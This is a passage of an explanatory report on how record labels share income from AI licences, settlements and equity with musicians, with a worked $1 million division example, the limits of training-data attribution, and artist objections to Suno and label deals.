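A record company can make money from an AI company in three ways, and a promise to share one kind of income may not cover the others.

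| Income | What is public about sharing it | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Licence fees | Universal and Warner say their AI licences will bring income to artists and songwriters | The percentages |
| Settlement money | Universal's artists will be compensated from its Udio settlement, according to Bloomberg Law | The method, and whether it reduces unpaid advances instead of paying cash |
| Gains on shares | All three majors agreed to share gains from Spotify | Whether they would do the same with Stability AI |

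Universal Music settled its lawsuit against the AI startup Udio, according to Bloomberg Law's *Universal Music Settles Lawsuit With AI Startup Udio* (2025). The Music Artists Coalition, an advocacy group, responded by asking whether the money would reach artists or be set against their unrecouped balances, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG’s Udio deal prompts questions from Irving Azoff*. In 2018, Sony paid artists Spotify money regardless of their unrecouped balances, while Warner set the money against those balances.

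Settlement money is particularly hard to divide because it pays for past copying, and the recordings copied may not be the ones a label later licenses. The songwriter Tiffany Red, who wrote "Replay" for Zendaya while signed to Universal, asked Planet Money what percentage of the settlement she would receive if "Replay" was among the songs used.

Houghton wrote that the labels keep all the proceeds of these deals. That goes too far if he meant that no artist receives a share, given what Universal has said, but the AFM alleges that session players have received none. *Action Required*, from the UK's Council of Music Makers, demands that musicians share in all AI income, including lump sums, equity and legal settlements.

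### Four ways to divide $1 million

Somebody first has to decide how large the pool of money for musicians is. News publishers often license their work to AI companies for a flat fee, but Kyncl said Warner takes a share of revenue, so its income grows with its partners', according to Music Business Worldwide's *Robert Kyncl talks Suno, AI, the value of music and more*. A flat fee is safer for the rights holder if the AI company fails.

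Suppose a label takes its share and has $1 million left to divide among three invented artists. Ana has recorded 700 pieces of background music, which get 10 per cent of the three artists' combined streams. Ben, a funk guitarist, has 250 recordings and 30 per cent of the streams. Cleo, a star singer, has 50 recordings and 60 per cent. The model makes instrumental parts, and users often ask for funk guitar. A perfect measurement, if one existed, would trace 30 per cent of the output to Ana's recordings, 50 per cent to Ben's and 20 per cent to Cleo's.

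| Method | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same flat fee for each artist | $333,333 | $333,333 | $333,333 |
| By catalogue size | $700,000 | $250,000 | $50,000 |
| By use, measured in plays | $100,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| By attribution of the output | $300,000 | $500,000 | $200,000 |

Each method has a weakness. A flat fee is the same however much an artist contributed. Paying by catalogue size encourages people to submit as many recordings as they can, good or bad. Plays are easy to count, but they measure what people listen to, and Cleo's hits may have had very little effect on what this model learned.

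Kyncl expects attribution to replace market share as more people create music with AI, and to favour "familiar iconic content". That makes sense for a remix service, where fans would pick Cleo's songs by name, but less so for a plugin that generates bass lines, where an obscure session band could be worth more than a star.

### Why attribution is hard

A remix service has a record of which song the user chose, so it can pay for that song. But a producer who asks Stable Audio for "muted electric guitar, slow soul" names no recording, and all of the model's training data may affect the result.

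The most direct way to test a recording's influence on the model would be to retrain the model without it and see how the output changes. Doing this for each of the 806,284 recordings used to train Stable Audio 2.0, at 104,000 chip-hours per run, would take about 84 billion chip-hours. Even then, the results could be misleading. If the model learned the same bass pattern from a hundred soul records, removing any one of them would change almost nothing, so the test would give each record almost no credit for the pattern.

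Methods that need less computation estimate a recording's influence from the model's internal calculations, or look for training recordings that sound like the output. Resemblance is poor proof of influence, because a generated guitar part may sound like Ben whether the model learned from him or from twenty players who share his style.

In July 2026 SOCAN, which collects royalties for Canadian songwriters, partnered with Musical AI, a start-up that sells attribution software. The software is meant to isolate each source's influence on an AI song and produce a report for calculating royalties, according to ArtistDirect's *SOCAN Partners with Musical AI to Secure Songwriter Rights in AI-Generated Music* (2026). SOCAN has approved Musical AI as a technology partner and will test its system for recording consent. Payment will come later, according to the title of Hypebot's *SOCAN and Musical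 AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* (2026). A songwriter who thinks her share is too low will find it hard to prove, because testing it would require retraining the AI model, which nobody can afford.

Stable Audio's Medium model can run on a producer's Mac with no internet connection, so Stability AI may never learn what it generated. Attribution or a count of uses would work only if the software reported back to the company, which would remove one of the reasons for running it locally.

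### What musicians receive from Stability AI

AudioSparx gets an undisclosed share of revenue from Stability AI, and the amount a typical composer receives is not public. The only individual figure to emerge is Anders's total of less than $100, which is a poor guide to what other musicians earn and may include nothing from AI. Stability AI owes no fee to the people whose Freesound recordings it used.

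Stability AI's partnerships with Universal and Warner have no published payment terms, so it is unclear whether musicians who test its tools get a fee, or whether those whose ideas shape a product are entitled to part of its sales. The three major labels are also not known to have promised artists part of any profit on their Stability AI shares.

A revenue share would also pay musicians little for the models that Stability AI gives away. If 10,000 small studios use Medium for free, the company earns nothing from them to share with musicians.

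### Musicians' objections and the replies

In June 2026, 31 organisations representing artists, songwriters and managers signed the EMMA letter. They want specific consent for each use, published revenue shares, and contracts that artists can sign without having to accept AI clauses. Annabella Coldrick, who runs the Music Managers Forum in the UK, told the labels that "these rights are not yours to sell". The IFPI, the labels' trade body, replied to the letter that the major labels had sued infringers and developed licences to protect artists, and that the music community is "strongest when united". Complete Music Update noted that the reply did not address how labels treat their own artists.

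A better argument for the labels is that artists sign with them partly so that they can license music without asking each time. A catalogue of a million songs also includes many by people who have died or can't be found, and if every artist had to agree, AI companies might go on training without permission. But training is harder to undo than streaming, especially if the contract requires the AI company to retrain its model only a limited number of times a year, as The Trichordist's *The AI “License” That Isn’t* warns. That seems a good reason to ask living artists first, even if a label has to use its own judgement for the rest.

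A smaller group of artists and activists published an open letter against Suno in February 2026. The signatories included the singer-songwriter Tift Merritt, David Lowery of the band Cracker and Blake Morgan, who runs the independent label ECR Music Group. They wrote that many musicians were "embracing responsible AI as a tool for creation", Hasnath reported, but they objected to the mass release of songs derived from their work, which dilutes royalties and can reward fraud. They called Suno a "smash and grab" business, according to WBUR's *Mass.-based AI song generator startup Suno angered the music industry*.

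Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, told the Associated Press that technology often moves faster than the law and that he had always wanted to work with the industry. Suno has since released models that it describes as licensed. Licensing addresses part of the complaint about permission, but a song made with a licensed model takes as much from the streaming royalty pool as one made with an unlicensed model.

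Stability AI's plan avoids much of that problem, because a producer who adds a generated shaker to a singer's track still releases one song by one singer. But the percussionist the producer would have hired loses work, or the composer whose sample the producer would have bought loses a sale. For these musicians, the AFM's dispute may matter more than the letter against Suno.

Independent companies are divided. Merlin has licensed independent labels' music to Udio, while Morgan signed the letter against Suno. Merritt worries that deals between labels and AI companies will leave out independent artists. Some are now getting their own offers. In November 2026 the AI company Sonilo agreed to pay to train on music from Symphonic, an independent distributor, though questions remained about royalties and consent, according to Hypebot's *AI Companies Want Independent Music. This Time, They're Asking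 Permission* (2026).

Supporters of AI tools have a strong example in Samuel Smith, a London singer-songwriter who has lost most of his guitar playing to Parkinson's disease. He hummed melodies into his phone, uploaded them to Suno and Udio, and made as many as 150 attempts to get a usable demo. He then played the demo to professional musicians, who recorded the piece. "AI is not replacing anything for me," he told Hasnath, and his use of it led to work for session players.

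Christopher Townsend writes lyrics with ChatGPT and uses Suno to produce chart-topping gospel songs by an invented singer who, he told the Associated Press, never gets sick or takes leave. Ruaidhri Mannion, who teaches music at Brunel University of London, thinks the tools could help more people work with other musicians, but warns that relying on them too much could cut out the failure and experiment through which musicians learn. These examples don't settle who should be paid for the music used to train these tools, since a licensed tool could have helped Smith just as much.

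### "Ethical" AI and certification

In a September 2026 article on "ethical AI", McEvoy treated Suno as the clearest example of a company changing its tone. Claims that use words like "ethical" are hard to check. A company may have a licence for every recording without any of the musicians' consent, and musicians may agree to terms that pay them almost nothing.

Fairly Trained, a non-profit that Ed Newton-Rex founded soon after leaving Stability AI, addresses part of this through certification. It certifies models whose developers had permission for their training data, and refuses those that rely on fair use. Permission can come from anyone with the right to give it, including a label or a music library. Anders's recordings could therefore meet the standard, because Navarr had the right to license them without his agreement.

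Bloomberg Law's *AI-Generated Music Poses Legal Quandaries Around Transparency* recommends that artists require AI companies to keep auditable records, so that the artists can check whether a model used their work and whether it stayed within the permission they gave. Stability AI's published total of AudioSparx recordings is useful, but a composer can't tell from it whether hers are included.
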